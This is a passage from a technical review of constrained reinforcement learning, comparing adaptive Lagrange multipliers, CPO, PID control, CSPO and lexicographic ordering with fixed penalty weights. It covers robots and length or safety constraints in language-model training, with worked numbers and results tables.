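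They nevertheless prove a guarantee that holds if the agent always follows the best policy for the current multipliers, the updates never stop, and some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. Under these conditions, the agent's behaviour over time meets every requirement with probability 1, and its average return is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the most by which it can miss a requirement. For the robot, $B = 50$ and $\eta = 0.02$, so the bound permits a loss of up to 25, although the actual loss is zero. Cutting $\eta$ to 0.002 lowers the bound to 2.5, but the multiplier then needs 12 updates instead of two to pass 2/3.

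The guarantee covers the sequence of policies as a whole, not the last one. A designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a robot that always sprints or always walks. The designer could instead save every policy and pick one at random for each episode, but that means storing many networks. Averaging the networks' parameters wouldn't work, because it doesn't average their behaviour.

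The solution that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose is state augmentation, which makes the multipliers part of the situation the policy responds to.

1. The policy receives the current multipliers as extra inputs.
2. It trains on many different multiplier values, each time maximising the matching weighted sum.
3. After training, the software keeps updating the multipliers while the agent works.

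Each multiplier is then a running record of how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. When the agent has spent too little time in a region, that region's multiplier rises above 1, and the agent goes there and stays until it has caught up.

An ordinary primal-dual learner has to relearn its policy each time the multiplier crosses a critical value. In one run on the hub task, its policy switched only after about 8,000 short episodes with the multiplier above 1, whereas the augmented policy switched immediately. Both met the requirements on average, but the ordinary learner fell further behind on them between switches.

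In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a map. All 100 runs met all four requirements. The test had no main objective, so it doesn't show how much return the method would give up on a realistic task. The method also requires software that can measure the costs after deployment, which may be difficult outside a simulator.

### Solving for the multiplier at every step

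Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which found a compromise on Ant-Circle where fixed penalties had failed, doesn't adjust its multiplier gradually. It calculates a new one for each policy update. From a batch of experience, it estimates the gradient $g$ of the main return and the gradient $b$ of the cost, then looks for the change in parameters $\Delta$ that solves

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi_k) + b^\top\Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta \le \delta$$

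The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the current one, since $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ approximates the KL divergence between them. The solution points in the direction $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, where $\nu$ is the multiplier.

If the cost is far enough below the limit, $\nu$ is zero and the algorithm optimizes only the reward. If the cost is exactly at the limit, $\nu$ is just large enough to cancel the part of the step that would raise the cost. If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back, the algorithm takes a step that only lowers the cost, regardless of reward. Finally, the algorithm checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

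Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the cost limit, but the bound is very loose. With their discount factor of 0.995 and divergence limit of 0.01, it allows an excess of about 5,600 times the largest expected cost advantage in any state. The cost limits in their experiments were 10 or less, so the case for CPO depends on how it performs in practice.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with a primal-dual method on two tasks, running in a circle and gathering objects, with up to three simulated robots per task. Both methods used the same kind of policy update. The paper reports the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training, but it often overcorrected or undercorrected before then.

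On Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations on the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its return. The comparison also depends on the multiplier's learning rate, for which the researchers tried two values and reported the better one.

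Later work was less favourable to CPO. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites a 2019 benchmark in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. Achiam worked on both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method.

### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller that keeps cost within a limit. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Its weakness is that the multiplier peaks just as the cost returns to the limit.

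Suppose the limit is 50 and the cost falls from 80 to 50 over four updates. The table compares two multipliers. The integral-only one is 0.01 times the accumulated excess over the limit, and the other adds 0.02 times the current excess to that.

| Cost | Current excess | Accumulated excess | Integral only | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 20 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
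| 60 | 10 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last row the cost no longer needs to fall, but the integral-only multiplier is at its peak and keeps pushing the cost down. The multiplier drops only after the cost has stayed below the limit for a while, which is too late to stop the next rise. The proportional term responds strongly at once and fades as the cost approaches the limit.

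The full method, PID control, adds a third term for the rate of change:

$$\lambda = \max\!\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P = K_D = 0.02$ and $I = 0$, a jump in cost from 30 to 45 makes the multiplier $-0.1+0.3 = 0.2$, so the penalty starts before the cost reaches 50.

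A simplified continuous version of training shows why the proportional term helps. If $x$ stands for the policy's parameters and $g$ for the excess cost, the ordinary update gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \alpha\,g(x)\nabla g = 0$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction $A$, so its solutions oscillate when friction is low. A proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta\,\nabla g\nabla g^\top$ to $A$, which can increase the friction but never reduce it.

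Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals while avoiding hazards. In one task, a four-legged robot with 12 joints had a cost limit of 50. With integral control alone, raising $K_I$ reduced the oscillations but eventually reduced the return too. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1, so $K_I$ could vary about a thousandfold and still work. On all four tasks where they made this comparison, the proportional term reduced total violations across most of the range.

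They also found that a very fast integral-only multiplier kept the cost under control but lowered the return, because it jumped between extremes so often that the robot spent many updates learning only to avoid cost.

With an adaptive multiplier, learning still depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies the four-policy robot's task returns by ten, the multiplier at which it switches from sprinting to walking rises from 2/3 to 6.7. With the same step size, the robot sprints for 12 updates instead of two before it first walks. Stooke and colleagues saw the same effect when they scaled rewards by 0.1 and 10. When they also rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, learning was nearly identical at both of those scales and the original one.

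PID control damps swings caused by delay. It can't make the four-policy robot settle, because every multiplier other than 2/3 selects a policy that misses the limit by at least 30. Neural-network policies change gradually and may settle between two behaviours, so the example is more extreme than most real training.

### Matching the correction to how easily the cost changes

More recent work tries to choose the size of the correction automatically. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) starts from the smallest change in parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit. If the cost exceeds the limit by $g$ and its gradient is $\nabla g$, that change has length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. With an excess of 10, the change has length 2 when the gradient has length 5, but only 0.2 when the gradient has length 50. An ordinary multiplier doesn't account for this, and pushes hardest where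 the cost changes most easily.

CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the policy is over the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction is zero once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

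Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The table gives each method's return on six of the tasks, with its cost in brackets. The methods in the ordinary multiplier and PID columns use the same underlying learning algorithm as CSPO.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | CPO | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
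| Humanoid | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |

Among these four methods, CSPO had the highest return within the limit on every task shown except HalfCheetah. There it scored 2,008, while PID scored 2,798 and also met the limit.

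PID did far worse than the ordinary multiplier on the navigation tasks in the last three rows, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Its settings may be the cause. Belouadah and colleagues list a single multiplier learning rate for PID across all tasks, but they set CSPO's $\alpha$ to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose a version that sets $\alpha$ from the size of the violation, so the designer doesn't have to choose it for each task.

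The contribution of the scaling itself is also uncertain. An older method, which adds a similar correction without adjusting for the gradient, scored 2,961 on Ant, clearly below CSPO. On PointGoal, it scored 23.1 to CSPO's 23.8, a difference within the uncertainty of five runs.

### How a badly chosen limit fails

Suppose the four-policy robot uses 10 units of energy standing still and the designer sets a limit of 5, which no policy can meet. The robot sprints once, and the multiplier jumps to 1.5. The robot then walks while the multiplier climbs by 0.3 per update. Once the multiplier passes 6, standing still becomes the best policy, but it still exceeds the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising by 0.1 per update forever. The energy cost now dominates completely, although the designer never chose a large weight. Software can impose a cap, but the multiplier will then reach it, stay there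 and act as a fixed weight.

A limit of 100 fails in the opposite way. Sprinting uses 80, so the multiplier stays at zero and the robot behaves as if the energy term were absent. This is fine if the designer doesn't mind any energy use up to 100, but not if they chose 100 as a safe upper bound and also wanted the robot to save energy, because a constraint adds no reward for staying further below the limit.

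A limit can also be achievable but so strict that the multiplier takes a long time to recover. If the required probability of safety is 99.9% and a poor early policy is safe only 60% of the time, one update adds 0.399 to the accumulated violation. Once the policy is perfectly safe, each update subtracts only 0.001, so undoing that update takes 399 more updates.

Peng and colleagues observed this in a simulation where a car tries to follow another closely without getting too near. They started from five unsafe policies. The multiplier rose sharply and the car became 100% safe, but its reward stayed poor because the multiplier then fell so slowly. They fixed this in the same test by adding nothing to the accumulated violation when the current violation was above 0.2, and only 30% of the current violation when it was between 0.05 and 0.2. A proportional term handled large violations instead.

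Their method was also fairly insensitive to its other settings. They varied $K_P$ and $K_I$ separately over sixteenfold ranges, with the required safety set at 90%. Safety stayed between 88.2% and 91.6%, and reward between 21.5 and 23.0. Fixed penalty strengths of 12 and 80 both failed to meet the requirement, and the larger one made training oscillate.

### Constraining success instead of cost

A designer often knows how well a robot must do its task but not how much energy that should take. The designer can then constrain the task return instead, minimising energy use while keeping the return at or above a threshold. If the four-policy robot must average a return of 70, it uses the least energy by walking in three quarters of its episodes and sprinting in the rest, for an average energy use of 35.

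*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) uses this form, in which the multiplier applies to the task reward. An untrained robot can't yet meet the threshold, so the multiplier starts high and the robot hardly considers the cost until it has learned the task. This automatic task-first curriculum addresses the problem of untrained robots learning to stand still. To keep a large multiplier from destabilising training, the researchers rescale the two terms so that their weights always add up to 1.

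The method was tested on a simulated humanoid that had to earn an average reward of at least 0.9 out of 1 per step while using as little force as possible. The table gives the average task reward, with the force penalty in brackets. The standard reward includes a fixed bonus for using little force.

| Task | No force term | Standard reward | Constraint on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.964 (37.2) | 0.952 (27.5) | 0.961 (5.6) |
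| Walking | 0.953 (26.8) | 0.957 (29.6) | 0.869 (21.6) |

When standing, the constrained humanoid used 80% less force than the one with the standard reward and performed the task equally well. When walking, the humanoid with the standard reward used more force than it did without a force bonus, so the bonus had no visible benefit and was neglected by the definition used here. The constrained humanoid used less force but fell slightly short of 0.9 over the whole episode, although it averaged 0.903 in the second half, once it was up and moving.

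The researchers also trained Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, to move at a chosen speed using as little power as possible. When they rewarded speed and penalised power with a fixed coefficient, the robot stood still at 0.003 and ran at about 1.25 metres per second at 0.001. No coefficient they tried produced a moderate speed. Capping the speed reward at the target helped, as these results for a target of 0.5 metres per second show.

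| Method | Speed relative to target (m/s) | Power penalty (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient 0.003 | −0.50 | 61 |
| Fixed coefficient 0.001 | +0.13 | 251 |
| Fixed coefficient 0.0003 | +0.13 | 333 |
| Fixed coefficient 0.0001 | +0.26 | 808 |
| Constraint on speed | +0.05 | 143 |

The constraint wasn't better at every speed. At a target of 0.1 metres per second, a fixed coefficient of 0.001 came as close to the target as the constraint did, with a lower penalty (104 watts rather than 127). But the designer would have had to find that coefficient, and it worked less well at higher speeds.

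A single multiplier made the Minitaur robot swing between moving too slowly and too fast during training. Bohez and colleagues reduced the swings by training a network to output a separate multiplier for each situation, so that the robot had to meet the speed threshold throughout the episode, not just on average.

Constraining speed instead of energy use also reverses the failures. If the required speed is unattainable, the multiplier on the task keeps rising and the robot neglects energy use. If the required speed is too low, the robot moves only that fast, and if it is zero, the robot doesn't move at all.

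### Limiting an exploration bonus

Some auxiliary terms have no natural limit. A novelty bonus encourages an agent to reach unfamiliar situations, which helps it find rare or distant rewards. The designer doesn't want novelty for its own sake, so there is no right amount to set as a limit. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues instead require that the bonus not reduce the main return.

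Their method, EIPO, trains two policies. One maximises the main reward plus the bonus, and the other maximises the main reward alone. The constraint is that the exploring policy must earn as much main reward as the best policy trained without the bonus, for which the second policy serves as an estimate. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on this constraint, the exploring policy trains on

$$R = (1+\lambda)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{novelty}}$$

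If the exploring policy earns less main reward than the other policy, $\lambda$ rises and the bonus loses influence. At $\lambda = 9$, the bonus has a tenth of its original weight relative to the main reward. If the exploring policy earns more, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the bonus regains its full weight. When neither policy has found any main reward, they are tied, so $\lambda$ does not rise to suppress exploration.

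The software alternates between the two policies to avoid collecting separate data for each at every step. It uses data from one policy to improve the other, and switches their roles when progress stalls. This works only while the policies behave similarly, so the update rule discourages them from diverging.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects appeared in new places every episode. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus kept visiting the corridor and did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO did slightly better than the agent with no bonus, which sometimes failed to find the goal. The multiplier fell at first, then rose after the agent began to earn the main reward, between 500,000 and a million frames into training.

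The same pattern appeared in Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, an agent with the novelty bonus did much better than one without it, but in *James Bond* it did much worse. EIPO matched the better agent in both games, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 games. However, the constraint offers little protection if the comparison policy, which is trained without the bonus, performs badly, because the exploring policy can then waste a lot of time on novelty and still meet the constraint.

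## Do constraints work better than fixed weights in training language models?

In most published comparisons, models trained with adaptive multipliers gave shorter and more accurate answers than models trained with a fixed penalty on length. But the researchers usually tried only one or a few fixed penalties, so another fixed weight might have done as well. The results are stronger evidence that adaptive multipliers let a designer reach a chosen length without searching for a weight.

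### Constraints on harm and on reward-model scores

Safe RLHF was one of two methods from 2023 that brought constraints into training on human feedback. It uses separate learned models to score how helpful and how harmful a response is, and maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) class Safe RLHF with methods that make a few policy updates for each change of the constraint's multiplier.

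Moskovitz and colleagues used a constraint to prevent over-optimisation of a reward model. Their method, Constrained PPO, sets a threshold at the score where over-optimisation starts. It then keeps the language model as close as possible to its starting point, measured by KL divergence, while holding the score at the threshold. With one reward model, the policy trains on

$$A = (1-\mu)\,A_{\text{KL}} + \mu\,A_{\text{reward}}$$

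At $\mu = 0.8$, the reward counts four times as much as staying close to the starting model. If the score exceeds the threshold, $\mu$ can become negative, and training pushes the score back down. The original method uses a tanh function to keep $\mu$ between −1 and 1.

Dai and colleagues re-implemented this method in their 2025 study of over-optimisation. They changed the bound because tanh slowed optimisation and their large batches left relatively few training steps. The tanh curve flattens near its limits, so at $\mu = 0.9$ a small change in the underlying number moves $\mu$ only 19% as far as it would near $\mu = 0$.

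The constraint held the proxy reward model's score near its threshold, but the score from the "gold" model, which stood in for human judges, kept changing. Responses with the same proxy score can evidently differ in quality. Dai and colleagues conclude that constraints on reward and fixed KL penalties both help mainly near the starting model, and that the multiplier adds instability. They used one learned reward model, while Moskovitz and colleagues used several rule-based rewards, so this is a limited test of the original method. Still, it gives little reason to prefer the constraint to a fixed penalty.

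### Limiting the average length

Length budgets allow a more direct comparison because software can count tokens exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, both maximise accuracy while limiting average length to a budget $B$. After each batch, they update the multiplier using the batch's average length $\bar L$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\!\Big(\Lambda,\;\max\!\big(0,\;\lambda_k + \eta\,\tfrac{\bar L - B}{B}\big)\Big)$$

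This is the usual multiplier update with a ceiling, $\Lambda$. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an average length of 3,000 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.005. A response of length $L$ with correctness reward $r$ then scores

$$R = r - \lambda\max\!\left(0,\frac{L}{B}-1\right)$$

The standard Lagrangian has no maximum in this formula, so it also rewards a response for falling further below the budget. Liu and colleagues tried that version on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%, and answers shrank to under ten tokens. The model later recovered and finished about as accurate as one trained with the maximum, at 37.2%. On a second model, removing the maximum lowered final accuracy from 48.3% to 47.4% and raised average length from 2,119 to 3,281 tokens.

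The two methods treat wrong answers differently. LACONIC gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then penalises any answer that exceeds the length budget $B$. Its suggested ceiling on the penalty's weight is $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed in training. With a budget of 1,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 1/3, so even the longest correct answer scores no lower than a wrong one.

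LEASH scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong answer −1, applies a length penalty, and clips the total to between −1 and +1. Li and colleagues added the clip to prevent extreme rewards, but it also means the length penalty can only affect correct answers, because wrong answers already score −1.

### What an average budget allows

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and the model uses 800 on an easy problem and 3,200 on a hard one. The average is 2,000, so the multiplier doesn't change. The response to one prompt can exceed the budget as long as others fall far enough below it.

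But the long answer may still lose reward, because the formula compares each response with the budget separately. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the 3,200-token answer loses 0.18. The easy problem's unused tokens can stop the multiplier from rising, but they don't cancel this penalty.

Liu and colleagues prove that penalising responses this way lowers accuracy by at most $B/L_{\max}$, compared with the best policy that meets the average budget. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, as in one of their main experiments, the bound is 50 percentage points. They acknowledge that the bound is often loose.

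The budget also applies only to the training problems. A model trained with a budget of 1,000 tokens averaged 1,049 on the MATH benchmark but 2,665 on the much harder 2024 AIME.

Limiting the average makes sense for length, since a single long answer only takes some extra computation. It is riskier for harm. If nine responses each have a harm score of −1 and the tenth has a score of +8, the average is −0.1. That meets Safe RLHF's limit, even though the tenth response may be very harmful.

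### LACONIC against fixed penalties

Liu and colleagues ran a small sweep of fixed multipliers on DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The fixed penalties used a budget of 1,000.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed $\lambda = 0.001$ | 46.8% | 3,396 |
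| Fixed $\lambda = 0.01$ | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed $\lambda = 0.05$ | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| Adaptive, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

Training on correctness alone shortened answers by a third, probably because the software capped training responses at about 4,000 tokens. Comparing LACONIC with the untrained model therefore overstates the constraint's effect. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC's answers were 29% shorter than the correctness-only model's, and its accuracy was 1.9 points higher.

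At a budget of 1,000, the adaptive run used 115 more tokens than the strictest fixed penalty but was 5.5 points more accurate. A fixed penalty between 0.01 and 0.05 could probably have matched the adaptive run's length. Judging by the results on either side, its accuracy would have been about 42%, so finer tuning would probably not have closed the gap.

This is the fairest of the comparisons with fixed penalties, but it covers only three penalty values on one small model. The largest is 0.05, whereas the adaptive multiplier was capped at 0.3 in a related experiment. The smallest fixed penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points while barely changing length, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

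The adaptive multiplier may do better because it can fall to zero. Once the average length has stayed within the budget for long enough, the model trains on correctness alone, whereas a fixed penalty still lowers the reward for every answer over the budget.

LACONIC still reduced accuracy on a larger model. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a budget of 1,000 reduced average length from 2,042 to 1,096 tokens and accuracy from 55.0% to 52.2%, compared with training on correctness alone.

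The method was not very sensitive to its step size. With a budget of 1,500, a tenfold range of step sizes gave accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Liu and colleagues also changed the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 without retuning anything else, whereas a fixed penalty would need a new search for each target length.

### LEASH against fixed penalties

Li and colleagues compared each adaptive run with one fixed penalty, equal to the adaptive multiplier's starting value. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with average tokens in brackets.

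| Model and budget | Untrained | Fixed penalty | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

The adaptive runs did better on both measures in the first two rows, but the third row is nearly a tie. The adaptive runs were also tuned more. For the 8,000-token budget, the researchers raised the multiplier's step size from 0.005 to 0.05 but left the fixed penalty at 0.2. They report no other values for the fixed penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how well a tuned one would have done.

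Results on general science and knowledge questions were mixed. With the 12,000-token budget, the fixed penalty reached 71.2% and the adaptive penalty 70.4%, both above the untrained model's 69.9%. With the 8,000-token budget, the adaptive penalty reached 69.3% and the fixed penalty 67.5%.

The multiplier in the 1.5-billion-parameter run also overshot, as Stooke and colleagues describe in robot control. It rose for about 150 steps and returned to nearly zero by step 450. Over the run, average training length fell from around 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the budget. The multiplier rises by 0.00625 per step at 9,000 tokens but falls by only 0.0025 per step at 2,000, so the penalty can continue long after the model has met the budget.

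### Constraining accuracy and minimising length

PALU, the method Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, reverses the problem. LACONIC and LEASH constrain length and maximise accuracy, whereas PALU constrains accuracy and minimises length. For each question $q$, it looks for the smallest token budget $L_q$ that keeps the success rate above a threshold $C$:

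$$\min L_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{success rate}(q, L_q) \ge C$$

In theory, a multiplier would rise whenever the success rate was too low. PALU replaces this gradual adjustment with a simple rule:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and the software stops each one at the question's current budget.
2. If at least 80% were correct the last time the model saw the question, the software cuts the budget by the gap between the longest correct answer and a lower quantile of the correct answers' lengths, which is the median in the main experiment.
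3. Otherwise, it resets the budget to the maximum of 16,000 tokens.

Suppose all eight answers would be correct if allowed to finish, and their full lengths are 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000, 4,500, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The median is 3,750, so the first cut is 4,250. If the model doesn't change, the budget goes from 16,000 to 11,750 and then 7,500. At 7,500, the 8,000-token answer is truncated but the other seven still pass, so the budget drops to 5,000. At 5,000, only six pass, and the budget returns to 16,000. In real training, the model also learns to write answers that fit the budget.

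Under this rule, easy questions can't make up for hard ones. The rule also doesn't limit average length, because a question the model solves only half the time keeps the full budget.

Gao and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as Li and colleagues. PALU raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 48.6% to 56.2% and cut length from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens. The most accurate length-penalty method in their comparison, ALP, which adapts to each question's difficulty, reached 53.4% with 3,979 tokens. A length reward from Kimi k1.5 reached 35.0% with 4,050 tokens.

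That comparison includes no run trained on correctness alone, so it can't show how much of the accuracy gain came from the constraint. It also has no sweep of penalty strengths. LACONIC lowered the same model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 24.2%, while PALU raised it from 28.5% to 40.0%. But PALU allowed answers four times as long during training and trained for many more updates, so the difference may have little to do with which quantity the researchers constrained.

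A second experiment used mathematics, logic and science questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters. The fixed-penalty baseline penalised answers longer than 8,000 tokens in every domain. The smallest model's science answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens, so the penalty barely changed their length. PALU shortened those answers too. This shows that separate budgets can work better than a single badly chosen limit, but it doesn't show that multipliers work better than fixed weights.

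### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Li, Ju and Shroff look for a guarantee that covers the final policy, not just the average over training. Their example has one prompt and two responses. Response A earns a helpfulness reward of 1 and a safety reward of −0.7, while response B earns 0 and 0.3. The average safety reward must be at least zero, so the model can produce A at most 30% of the time. The reference model produces A 30% of the time, which makes it the best policy.

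At a multiplier of 1, both responses have a total reward of 0.3, so a KL penalty keeps the model at the reference. This improves on the four-policy robot example, where nothing favored the right mixture at the right multiplier. But with the researchers' KL coefficient of 0.05, small errors in the multiplier change the best policy a lot. It chooses A 76% of the time at a multiplier of 0.9 and about 5% of the time at 1.1. Ordinary updates kept oscillating in this example.

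Their optimistic method settled down. It anticipates the next change by replacing the current constraint violation $g_t$ with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If the violation falls from 30 to 20, the update uses 10, so the pressure eases before the model reaches the limit. Over many updates, these values add up to the accumulated violation plus the latest violation, apart from a constant. The method therefore works like the integral and proportional terms of a PID controller.

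The researchers prove that the last policy and multiplier approach the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof assumes exact updates, suitable step sizes and bounded rewards. It also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, that the reference model gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability, and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses.

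For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy gets close to the optimum, and this requires further assumptions, including that each update is nearly exact. The remaining error depends partly on the minimum response probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and every 100-token response allowed, that minimum must be below $10^{-517}$, so the guarantee may be of little use for real models.

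They also tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using Safe RLHF's learned reward and harm models. The optimistic version scored better on both helpfulness and safety than ordinary multiplier updates. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that made the ordinary method unstable, and they included no fixed-weight run. The same learned models provided both the training signal and the evaluation, so the test can't show whether people would find the responses safer.

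Liu and colleagues prove that LACONIC's multiplier also converges, but they assume that average length changes smoothly with the multiplier. This assumption rules out the sudden switches at critical weights that cause oscillation.

### Is a threshold easier to choose than a weight?

For length, a constraint is usually easier to set than a fixed weight. A developer who wants answers to stay within about 2,000 tokens can state that limit directly, whereas a penalty weight of 0.05 has no obvious meaning. But the developer still needs to know how much the limit will reduce accuracy. Tightening the limit from 12,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered the accuracy of LEASH's larger model by 4.5 points.

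An accuracy threshold such as PALU's is also easy to interpret, but the developer can't tell from it how much computation the model will use. The developer also has to choose the quantile that determines how fast budgets shrink. In Gao and colleagues' tests, larger cuts shortened answers faster but slightly reduced accuracy.

Thresholds on learned scores are much harder to choose. To find one for Constrained PPO, Dai and colleagues trained several times without a constraint, noted the learned score at which the gold model's score began to fall in each run, and used the most cautious value. This may take as many runs as searching for a weight, and it requires a trusted judge of quality.

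A harm score learned only from comparisons between pairs of responses has a further problem, because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If every score were 5 higher, the scores would fit the data equally well, but a limit of zero would be much stricter. To set a meaningful limit, the developer needs separate judgements about which responses are acceptable.

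## Does a strict priority order between objectives avoid the problem?

Ranking the objectives instead of weighting them stops a lower objective from dominating, but often causes the trained policy to neglect it. In a lexicographic order, a lower objective counts only among policies that are equally good on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word affects alphabetical order only when the first letters match. Exact ties between policies are rare, so the lower objective may never count.

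More formally, start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies and keep only the best ones on each objective in turn:

$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : J_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi')\Big\}$$

Here $J_i$ is the expected return on objective $i$. A policy that is still in the set after the last objective is lexicographically optimal.

### Ranking the four-policy robot's objectives

The table applies four priority rules to the robot's behaviors, listed here with their task return and energy cost: idle (0, 0), walk (60, 20), jog (70, 50) and sprint (100, 80).

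| Rule | Left after the first objective | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, then task | idle | idle |
| Highest task return, then cost | sprint | sprint |
| Task return within 30 of the best, then cost | jog, sprint | jog |
| Cost of at most 50, then task | idle, walk, jog | jog |

In the first two rows, a single policy scores highest on the first objective, so the second has no effect. The robot idles regardless of how much task reward it could earn by moving, or sprints regardless of how much energy that takes.

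The other two rules create ties on purpose, and both choose jog, which no weight could select.

The tolerance in the third rule has critical values of its own. The robot sprints if the tolerance is below 30, jogs from 30, walks from 40 and idles from 100. A designer may find a tolerance easier to choose than a weight because the tolerance is in units of task return, but a small change in it can still switch the robot's behaviour.

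Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, point out that a strict order can be too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large cost saving. They add slack, which is a tolerance for some loss on a higher-priority objective, and let the order depend on the situation. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, using those roads comes first, with no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time comes first, but with some slack to allow a somewhat slower route with more automated driving.

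### Filtering actions one objective at a time

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn the order into learning algorithms. The version for Q-values works as follows.

1. The software learns a separate Q-value for each objective.
2. In each situation, it keeps the actions whose first Q-value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
3. From those, it keeps the actions within $\tau$ of the best on the second objective, and so on down the list.
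4. The agent picks one of the remaining actions, apart from occasional random exploration.

Suppose actions A, B and C have Q-values of 10, 9.95 and 9 on the first objective and 1, 5 and 9 on the second. With a tolerance of 0.1, A and B pass the filter on the first objective, and the agent picks B because it has the higher value on the second. With no tolerance, the agent picks A. Learned Q-values contain errors, so they almost never tie exactly even when the true values are equal, and the software needs some tolerance to treat them as tied.

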